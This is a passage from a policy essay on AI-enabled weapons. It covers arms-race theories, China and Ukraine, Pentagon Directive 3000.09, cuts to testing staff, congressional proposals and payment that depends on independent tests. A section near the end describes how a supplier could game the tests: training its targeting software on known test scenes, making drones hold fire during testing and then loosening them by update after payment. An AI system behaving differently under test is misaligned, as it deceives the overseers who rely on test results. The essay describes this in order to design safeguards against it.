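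Legislators may write such a law badly, though. If it bans "fully autonomous" weapons without defining the term, the Pentagon can comply by having a person approve each target in a few seconds. Congress also has trouble checking secret programmes, and a rule written for today's models may not fit those built five years from now. A company can change its terms much faster. If it knows its newest model has a particular fault, it can restrict the affected uses before any committee holds a hearing.

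The two kinds of limit can therefore work together, with Congress banning the uses it considers unacceptable and suppliers restricting uses that a particular model cannot yet handle safely. But a ban in American law would not bind other countries, and its opponents would argue that China would go ahead with the weapons the United States had given up.

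## Whether profit or rivalry between states drives the build-up

If the United States stopped building AI weapons, China and Russia could continue. Many people conclude that the weapons exist because of rivalry between states. On this view, companies profit from the build-up but do not cause it, so the final step in the critics' argument is wrong.

### The case for rivalry

Rivalry between states can drive a build-up even without greedy companies. A government cannot be sure what a neighbour intends, so it arms in case of attack. The neighbour sees the new weapons, cannot be sure what they are for, and arms too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

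The Soviet Union is the best evidence that an arms build-up does not require profit. It had no private arms companies and still held roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s.

The timing of American build-ups also supports the rivalry explanation. In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze called for a large increase in defence spending. President Truman held back until North Korea invaded the South that June, and the defence budget then roughly tripled within three years. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, says that the Cold War and the Korean invasion made a large peacetime arms industry "more or less unavoidable". When the Soviet Union collapsed, American military spending fell by about a third in real terms, although the contractors still had their lobbyists and supporters in Congress.

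The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Cold War Resartus* disputes that the American weapons business grew solely in response to the Soviet threat, and looks at what aircraft executives were saying as early as 1943. They may well have wanted a permanent industry before the Cold War gave them a justification for one, but their orders collapsed in 1945.

These episodes show that military spending rises and falls with the threat, but the threat may not explain all of it. In the late 1990s the United States had no rival of comparable strength and still spent far more than any other country. Domestic explanations are most useful for the spending that the threat doesn't explain.

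### Kurth's follow-on imperative

In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), the political scientist James Kurth proposed the best-known domestic explanation, the "follow-on imperative". When a big aerospace production line is about to finish an order, the government gives it another, usually for a similar product. Boeing went from the Minuteman missile to an improved Minuteman, and Lockheed from the Polaris submarine missile to Poseidon. The plant, its workers and the local member of Congress all need the next contract by a predictable date.

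Kurth added a "bail-out imperative", in which the government gives contracts to companies in financial trouble. General Dynamics lost more than $400 million on its airliners around 1960. In 1962 it won the contract for the F-111 fighter-bomber, although the military's selection board had preferred Boeing's design.

In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations with the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. His follow-on and bail-out imperatives fitted many of these decisions but not MIRV, the technology that lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Strategic and bureaucratic explanations fitted MIRV better, and he concluded that no single theory was enough.

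Other scholars were divided. Steven Rosen, who edited a 1973 collection of tests of the theory, judged it "remarkable how well" it had withstood criticism, according to a chapter by David Gibbs excerpted in Perlego's *Military-Industrial Complex*. Eugene Gholz found a counterexample in 2000. Curtiss-Wright was the second-largest American military contractor of the Second World War. Despite its size and connections, it was out of the aircraft business within a few years because the armed forces preferred other companies' designs.

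Kurth later thought the follow-on imperative had weakened. In his encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex*, he wrote that most analysts saw substantial evidence for it from the 1960s to the 1980s, but that after the Cold War the government let Grumman, a major contractor, go out of business. He also thought the evidence was largely against the older charge that the complex pushes countries into war. The American armed forces have generally wanted new weapons but been reluctant to use them.

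Follow-on orders are also hard to interpret, because a sensible buyer might place the same ones. The company that built the last submarine missile probably knows most about building the next, and an idle production line is slow to restart. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions* compared four munitions after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and found that output rose most for those the American military had already been ordering. An order that keeps a factory busy can therefore be both a favour to the company and a reasonable precaution.

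The follow-on imperative should mostly work against AI weapons, contrary to what critics fear, because it favours products with existing factories. In 2026, Congress added more money for F-35s than for the Pentagon's main drone office. Targeting software is more like MIRV, because it is a new technology that the military adds to weapons it already has. The imperative could start to favour drones as companies open large factories for them, such as Anduril's Arsenal-1. In ten years those factories may need follow-on orders too, regardless of what China is doing.

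### Why legislators vote for weapons

If local contracts drive the build-up, legislators from districts with arms factories should vote for weapons more often than others. Researchers have tested this by comparing the votes of members of Congress with their ideology and with the defence money going to their state or district.

In congressional votes on weapons, ideology usually matters more than local economic interests. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found in 1974 that it explained senators' votes on a missile defence system better than their states' economic stake in it. James Lindsay reached a similar result in 1990 for votes on nuclear weapons programmes. *Beyond party*, by Bendix and Jeong, examined amendments from 1971 to 2016 that would limit presidential spending on defence programmes and foreign aid. It found that ideology most consistently determined who proposed and supported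 the limits. But it compared ideology mainly with party loyalty, so it offers little evidence about the influence of local defence factories.

These findings count against the crudest version of the critics' claim, that legislators trade their votes for a plant. They fit the rivalry explanation better, because hawks and doves disagree mostly about how dangerous foreign countries are.

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* argues that most earlier research counted only what constituents earn by supplying the military and left out their economic stake in the wider goals of security policy. For example, a U.S. state that exports to Asia has a reason to want a strong navy in the Pacific even if it builds no ships. This omission is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the earlier research.

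Ideology and local interest are also hard to separate. Voters who work at a missile plant may elect someone who already supports building missiles and who then votes sincerely for what the plant needs. When a contractor has suppliers in most states, local contracts cannot explain why senators vote differently, even if they explain why the programme passes.

*The Many Lines of Defense*, a study of how the United States buys weapons, argues that what gets built depends on a shifting balance among companies, armed services and legislators, and that neither strategic need nor a unified military-industrial complex determines it.

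### How each cause strengthens the other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote down a simple model of an arms race in the 1930s. It shows why the question "profit or rivalry?" may have no clean answer. For two countries, A and B:

- Change in A's arms = k × (B's arms) − a × (A's arms) + g
- Change in B's arms = k × (A's arms) − a × (B's arms) + h

The number k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a is how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h represent whatever pushes each country to arm regardless of the other's weapons. Richardson meant them to represent grievances between nations, but they can also represent pressure from companies, generals and legislators.

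The race settles when both changes are zero. Solving the two equations gives:

- A's arms = (a × g + k × h) / (a² − k²)

With a = 1 and k = 0.8, the denominator is 0.36, so one more unit of domestic pressure in A raises A's arms by 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8, and B's by 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2. A adds one unit in response to the pressure, B responds with 0.8, A responds with 0.64, and so on in ever smaller steps.

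| Strength of reaction (k) | Rise in A's arms | Rise in B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

If k reaches 1, the two countries never settle and the build-up goes on without limit.

In the third row, A's lobbyists directly caused only 1 of the 2.8 units. A's generals could truthfully say that they needed the other 1.8 because of B's weapons, and B's generals could say the same about A's. But none of the increase would have happened without the lobbyists. Some Cold War critics described something like this when they argued that the American and Soviet military-industrial complexes sustained each other.

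The model also weakens the critics' argument, because g need not come from anyone's profit. A dispute over Taiwan would push both countries to arm even if every factory sold its weapons at cost.

Nobody has measured how strongly a state's spending on AI weapons responds to a rival's. Statistical studies of American and Soviet military budgets often found that each country's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than the other country's. This could mean that the two countries responded only weakly to each other, or that governments respond to a rival too slowly for the effect to show in yearly figures.

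### How a race lowers care

Richardson's equations count weapons but leave out how well they were tested. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much care competitors take in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Its reasoning also applies to AI weapons, though imperfectly.

Each team in the model has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

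Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. This gives the follower a payoff of about s − 0.3, compared with s × (1 − e) if it accepts defeat, where e measures the enmity between the teams. To remove the follower's incentive to overtake, the leader must keep s no higher than 0.3 / e. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 40 percent. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still remove that incentive. If the teams are equally skilled, any enmity drives safety to zero.

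Armstrong and his colleagues found that having more teams, and more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that more information can too, because teams that know how close the race is reduce their safety precautions accordingly.

The teams could be countries that fear each other or companies in one country that want the same contract. A company that would go bankrupt without the order has a high e for reasons unrelated to China. The model therefore predicts careless work from commercial competition alone, and equally from rivalry between states that own all their arms factories.

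Both models leave out a great deal. An arms race has no single finish line, since armies buy new drones every year and can correct faults in the next batch. Testing delays a weapon, but an army that wants to win still has some reason to test, because a drone that attacks its own side is a bad weapon. That reason is much weaker for the rare failures that could start a war. Richardson also assumed that each country reacts to the other's actual weapons, but governments react to estimates, which were far too high during the "missile gap". Both models treat a country or team as a single decision-maker, which hides any conflict between a general who wants tests and a supplier who wants to deliver. They also omit negotiation between the two sides.

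### China: state arms makers and private AI suppliers

China looks like a natural test of whether profit drives the build-up, because large state-owned groups such as Norinco and AVIC make most of its weapons and no legislature can add aircraft to the budget to please voters in a district. China has still made AI a military priority. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the leadership in 2020 affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, as part of its plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035.

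But the profit motive exists in China too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 contracts for AI equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned arms makers. The centre estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In its second study, published in 2025 and covering 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, state-owned groups were among the biggest winners, but private newcomers made up most of the suppliers that had won more than one contract.

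The data cover only contracts the military made public, so the most sensitive weapons are probably missing. Many of the contracts are for work such as maintenance and intelligence analysis. The number of suppliers is also a poor guide to who gets the most money.

State-owned and private companies are also not fully separate. Reuters reported that state-owned Norinco unveiled a military vehicle in 2025 that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a private AI company. Several state-owned groups have subsidiaries with private shareholders. Even managers who own no shares depend on orders for their careers, and officials can take bribes. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had once run weapons purchasing, for corruption.

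The clearest difference between China and the United States is in whether companies can refuse government demands. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the security services on request. A Chinese supplier could therefore hardly keep the kind of limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

The Chinese case therefore partly supports the rivalry objection, because it shows that a state can pursue AI weapons without campaign donations or legislators whose districts depend on weapons factories. It doesn't show what a state would do if no companies profited from selling it AI, because the Chinese military chose to buy much of its AI from companies that do.

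### Russia and Ukraine: demand from the battlefield

Ukraine wants AI weapons because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres of flight. Engineers responded with software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has picked it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such software can raise the share of drones that hit from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. If those figures are even roughly right, military need is enough to explain Ukraine's demand, without any lobbying by arms companies.

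Ukraine's government used profit to get weapons it already wanted. The country had a handful of drone makers before the full-scale invasion and several hundred by 2025. The government attracted some of them by letting them earn a profit of up to 25 percent on drones.

Russia responded to the same conditions with an industry that the state largely controls through the conglomerate Rostec. Rostec's chief executive, Sergei Chemezov, has publicly complained that military orders bring in hardly any profit. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and choose targets by itself using an Nvidia processor. An enemy's description of a weapon deserves some caution, but Russia has clearly been automating its drones despite thin margins.

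The Belfer Center cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The war in Ukraine is one likely reason. Another is that AI improved quickly in those years, which gave armed forces more to buy.

War can also create the domestic pressure that critics worry about. Once the fighting ends, hundreds of Ukrainian companies will have factories and workers but far fewer orders. Some will look for customers abroad, and others will press their own government for the kind of follow-on contract that Kurth described. An industry that began because of an invasion could then keep producing weapons for commercial reasons.

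### What one country could change alone

Richardson's equations give a rough idea of what one country could achieve by reforming its own industry. With g and h both equal to 1, and a = 1 and k = 0.8 as before, each country settles at 5 units of arms. If A halves its domestic pressure, A settles at 3.6 units, a fall of 28 percent, and B settles at 3.9, a fall of 22 percent, although B has changed nothing at home.

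That is a large effect for a reform in one country, but it depends on assumptions that favour the reformer. If companies and their allies account for only a fifth of A's domestic pressure, removing their influence completely cuts A's arms by 11 percent and B's by 9 percent. If B follows a fixed plan regardless of what A does, B's arms don't fall. China's goal for 2035 might be such a plan. In every version, A ends up with fewer weapons than B, which opponents of reform would warn about.

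A country acting alone can do more about how carefully it tests its weapons than about how many are built. A flash war can begin with a mistake by either side's weapons. If countries A and B are equally likely to make the first mistake, and A halves its own rate of mistakes through better testing, the combined rate falls by a quarter even if B does nothing. A can do this without trusting B or waiting for it, and the testing also makes A's own soldiers safer.

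Armstrong's model suggests that a country can easily do extra testing when it is well ahead or when the tests take weeks. Extra testing is much harder when the rivals are level and the tests take a year, because each government fears that the other will use the time to advance. Reform at home could therefore plausibly remove the carelessness caused by a company's need to deliver before its money runs out, but reducing the carelessness caused by fear of a rival would probably take an agreement that binds both countries.

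## Procurement rules and independent testing as a brake

A government is usually the biggest customer of the arms companies on its territory, so it can decide what they have to do to get paid. If it makes every bidder pass the same test, a careful company no longer loses the contract to a careless one. Such a rule works before anyone has been hurt, unlike liability, and it also binds every rival, which one supplier's own limits can't do. The weakness is that the officials who write and enforce the rule work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

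### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group of targets, but not a type of target. A drone sent after a column of tanks that its operator has seen on video is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

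A new weapon goes through these steps:

1. The armed service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Non-lethal devices that only disable equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too.
2. Before formal development, three people must approve any other autonomous weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The design has to account for risks to people and things that are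 not targets, and the service needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
3. The service tests the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it, and looks for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
4. Before the weapon enters operational use, senior officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They now need test results instead of plans, along with trained operators, controls those operators understand, a final legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in use. The service must also have shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
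5. If the service later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use, the weapon needs both approvals again.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver lifts the two approvals and their conditions but leaves in place the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. An urgent weapon should therefore still be tested, but no senior official outside the service has to look at the results first.

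The second approval applies to prototypes as soon as troops use them in operations, so a company can't avoid it by selling under an other transaction agreement. The first approval has less effect on defence technology start-ups, which may finish a design before the Pentagon opens a programme. Reviewers can still reject such a design, but they have had no part in shaping it.

The directive also sets no numerical standard for safety. It calls for the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That is sensible up to a point, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. But it leaves the reviewers, who all answer to the defense secretary, to decide what is acceptable. In 2026 one of them was Emil Michael, who was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their technology.

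### What the directive leaves out

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

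Decision-support systems are the bigger gap. Software that finds and ranks possible targets counts as semi-autonomous at most if an operator makes the final decision, so it does not need senior review. American planners used Maven to prepare the strike on the school in Minab, and that use would not have triggered a review. A provision in the House version of the 2027 NDAA would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

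Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would go further, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They say people read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software that commands the drones may select the target. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets by itself. They also think Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that the United States should start experimenting now. Because they favor faster adoption, their call for a broader rule is decent evidence that the gap is real. But their definition would still not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person approves each strike.

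It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process before the 2023 revision. The services may have had no weapons that needed it. Or they may have kept a person in the loop, or stuck to exempt defensive weapons, to avoid the paperwork, in which case the rule restrained them even though no review took place. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't find out which explanation is right.

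### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It requires AI that is reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, and calls for plans for a test range if Congress pays for one. But it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

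The government's buying power could make suppliers test more, but the memorandum also uses it to discourage them from limiting how their AI systems are used. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

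In April 2026 the US armed forces approved new targeting doctrine that foresees future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply describes current practice, so it does not contradict what the doctrine foresees.

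### Fewer testers

In 1983 Congress created an office for operational testing inside the Pentagon because it did not trust the armed services to rigorously test weapons they wanted to buy. The office's director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. The manufacturer's staff may take part in those tests only in roles they would also have in combat.

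Realistic tests can apparently stop a weapon even when it is already in production and has an armed service's support. An early case was the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun whose computer picked out targets from radar and ranked them. In one trial, the target was a hovering drone with reflectors that made it easier for the radar to find. The gun did badly in more realistic tests in 1985, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August because it offered only marginal improvements. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

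In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office from 94 people to 46. In his memo he estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year, most of which must have come from spending less on contractors, since 48 salaries cost a small fraction of that. He cited an internal review that had found the office doing redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Unnamed officials told CNN that another motive was the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

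The central testing office exists because the services have a stake in the results of their own tests. The charge that it is redundant has some basis, since the services do run tests and Directive 3000.09 requires them with or without central oversight. But the office also writes the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether the largest programmes have met them, and it now has half as many staff to do this work.

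The Pentagon also cut the staff who help commanders avoid killing civilians. About 200 people were doing this work by the end of the Biden administration, some 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that Congress had written into law. ProPublica reported in 2026 that around 90 percent of the programme was gone, and that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. Hegseth has argued more generally that the armed forces should concentrate on lethality and that restrictive rules of engagement hold soldiers back. The Joint Staff says the new targeting doctrine puts more emphasis on civilian harm.

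These cuts also matter for testing, because a test of targeting software cannot show whether a building on an old target list has since become a school, as happened at Minab. The civilian-harm staff's job included checking for such changes.

Testers are also scarce at lower levels of the department. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches these tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too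 few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. Officials who ignored the tenets also broke no rule, because the tenets are only a memo.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Until recently, Congress mostly asked for information. The NDAA for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees when it waives Directive 3000.09. It also set up a team to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and ordered AI security standards for the Pentagon to write into suppliers' contracts. None of these provisions bans a weapon or sets a standard that a weapon must meet.

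The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its version of the 2027 NDAA would turn much of the directive into law. As the Arms Control Association describes them, its clauses would:

- require that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force;
- require that people can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that it keeps records of the data and logic behind each target it selects;
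- make the existing senior review a legal duty, with criteria for the tests;
- put the operational testing office in charge of checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions;
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee largely copied a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted the text. Its main effect would be to stop a defense secretary from loosening the rules alone. It would not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The record of each targeting decision might matter most in practice, because investigators could use it after a strike like the one on Minab. A supplier whose software picked the wrong target could no longer blame the operator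 without evidence.

However, the same bill would give more work to a testing office that the Pentagon wants to shrink. Its section 917 would also authorise a new command for autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command whose purpose is to field drones would then run the tests that could delay them, which is the conflict of interest Congress tried to remove in 1983.

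The House bill includes a reporting programme for AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House and Senate plans for incident reporting are similar enough that some version could survive negotiations.

As of early December, Congress had not decided whether to adopt the Senate rules. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats blocked debate on the whole bill in July over Iran and the bill's total cost, so the rules stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA to be settled together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the rules drop out of this year's law, they will have a better-placed sponsor next year, because Reed is in line to chair the committee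 from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two bans are close to the limits that Anthropic refused to drop. The Senate committee's text would instead let a lethal weapon choose its own targets if it has passed its reviews. Under Slotkin's bill, it would be hard to decide what counts as authorisation. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a valley has authorised killing in one sense, but has not authorised the attack on any particular vehicle, including an ambulance that the drone mistakes for a tank.

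Outside groups mostly want Congress to act through the same annual law, the NDAA. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust rules on safety, ethics and legal obligations in the 2027 version. Ayoub, of the Brennan Center, also worries about civil liberties. The Senate committee's text would address much of the safety concern, but it does less for civil liberties because it is vaguer about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills.

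### Rights to data and repair

Independent testers need access to the model and details of its training. If the supplier owns the software and will not share these, the testers can only try it out and record what it does. They may also be unable to tell whether an update changed how the weapon picks targets. When they do find a fault, the military has to wait for the supplier to fix it, and has to pay what the supplier charges.

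*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both the House and Senate versions of the bill would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government share a supplier's technical data with other companies doing government work, but not for commercial use. The Senate's version is narrower and leaves open how the rights would apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers. This is a serious omission for AI weapons, because their software often comes from those companies. A similar attempt to include a right to repair in the previous year's NDAA failed.

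Companies object that they paid for the development and that a rival could get their work through the government. The objection is fair from a start-up whose code is nearly all it owns. Congress could address much of it with a narrower right that covers only testing. The supplier would deposit each version of its model with a government laboratory, which could examine and test it but not pass it on. Testers could then see what they are approving, though suppliers would be no easier to replace.

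### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk AI to test it, document it and make human oversight possible. These requirements do not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it. Lawmakers explained that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. If a company sells the same software to a police force or a hospital, the Act applies to that sale. The public version of a general-purpose model may therefore have to meet the Act's requirements while a version built only for an army does not.

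The European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for military research and development from 2021 to 2027, may not pay for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. It may still fund defences against such weapons.

The European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons applies at the best time, before anything has been built, and a company that doesn't comply loses only the grant. But the rule requires only that human control be possible, and it covers only strikes on people. The fund also spends just over €1 billion a year, compared with EU members' defence budgets of about €343 billion in 2024. A company that wants to build a weapon the fund excludes can seek money from a national government or investors.

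### Paying only after an independent test

A buyer can go further and withhold part of the payment until independent testers are satisfied. American procurement rules already allow payments tied to defined results. The following figures are invented.

Suppose the Army places a $200 million order for 2,000 drones that choose their own targets. It pays $140 million on delivery. Government testers then show the drones' software 300 scenes that contain no valid targets, only ambulances, school buses and friendly vehicles. The Army pays the remaining $60 million only if the software attacks nothing.

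| How often the software wrongly attacks | Chance of passing | Average payment from the $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scene in 100 | 5% | $3 million |
| 1 scene in 1,000 | 74% | $44 million |
| 1 scene in 10,000 | 97% | $58 million |

Suppose the software wrongly attacks in 1 scene in 100, and the company could make it ten times safer for $20 million. If the Army paid on delivery, this work would only reduce the company's profit. If payment depends on the test, the work raises the average payment by about $41 million, so the company does it. Another tenfold improvement would raise the average payment by only $14 million, so the company wouldn't make it if it also cost $20 million.

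The easiest way for a supplier to game this test is to find out what the scenes look like. If the testers reuse an old set, or the supplier has watched earlier trials at the same range, it can train the software on those scenes. The software could then pass every time and still attack 1 ambulance in 100 elsewhere.

The company could also program the drone to hold fire whenever its software is uncertain. That drone will pass the test, and once the company has been paid, it can send out an update that makes the drone fire readily enough to be useful.

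Allowing retakes is another weakness. Software with a 5 percent chance of passing needs about 20 attempts on average. If each attempt costs the company $500,000, it will spend about $10 million, half the cost of an honest repair, to collect the $60 million. Or, before signing the contract, the company could persuade officials that scenes with smoke or damaged vehicles are too unrealistic to include in the test, which would look like ordinary technical advice.

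The Army can address each of these problems. Testers can write new scenes and keep them secret, require the drone to hit real targets in the same trial, and test again after every important update. The contract can allow one retake and reduce the payment after that. This takes skilled testers who do not want a job with the company, and the government has been letting testers go.

Even an honest test of this size gives little evidence about very rare errors. To be 95 percent confident that the software wrongly attacks in fewer than 1 scene in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 scenes without a mistake. They could run that many only in simulation, which leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. Payment after a test is therefore a good way to remove common faults but a poor way to prevent rare ones. Like liability, it also does little to prevent a flash war.

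### Delay, secrecy and waivers

Companies and commanders both complain about delay. If the test in the example takes six months and the company borrows at 10 percent a year, waiting for the $60 million costs it $3 million. A start-up that is short of cash might not survive the wait, so a rule meant to make companies more careful could leave the Army with fewer suppliers. The government can reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself and giving the testers a deadline.

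Delay is more dangerous for soldiers under attack. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo sets a ten-day target for legal reviews and allows interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

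Some of the memo removes waste without reducing safety. A service may no longer repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed. Other parts favour approval, because an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. That may be justified for defences against drones, since most of their targets have nobody on board, though the Patriot also defended against uncrewed targets and killed three airmen. It would be much harder to justify for a weapon that targets people. Directive 3000.09 already makes roughly this distinction by exempting supervised defences from senior review, and it would make sense to limit the memo's fast route to those defences.

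The Pentagon has good reason to keep test scenarios and the faults they reveal secret, because an enemy who knew which decoys had fooled a drone would buy them. This doesn't justify hiding the fact that a review took place. The Pentagon could publish each year how many weapons its senior officials had reviewed, how many they had rejected and how many had received waivers, without naming any of them. At present, congressional committees may learn some of this, but the public cannot tell whether the main American safeguard on autonomous weapons has ever stopped one.

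Waivers are the hardest of these problems, because a rule needs an exception to work in wartime but may not bind anyone if the exception is easy to get. The directive's waiver requires only "urgent military need" and has no expiry date. The White House's June memorandum is stricter about a different waiver, for agencies that want to keep a supplier they should have dropped. That waiver lasts at most a year, and the agency must report it in writing to the president's advisers within 30 days. If Congress put the same two conditions on waivers for autonomous weapons, the armed forces could still use an unreviewed weapon in an emergency, but they would have to submit it for review within a year.

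## Limiting profits, public ownership and converting arms factories

Even under testing rules and conditional payments, arms companies have a reason to want more orders. Some reformers have proposed capping the companies' profits or taxing them away, putting the companies under public ownership, or converting their factories to civilian work. Governments have tried several of these ideas, usually to save money rather than to reduce the number of weapons.

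An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an attack drone costs $2,500 to make and an army has $1 billion to spend.

| Profit as a share of cost | Price of a drone | Drones the army can buy |
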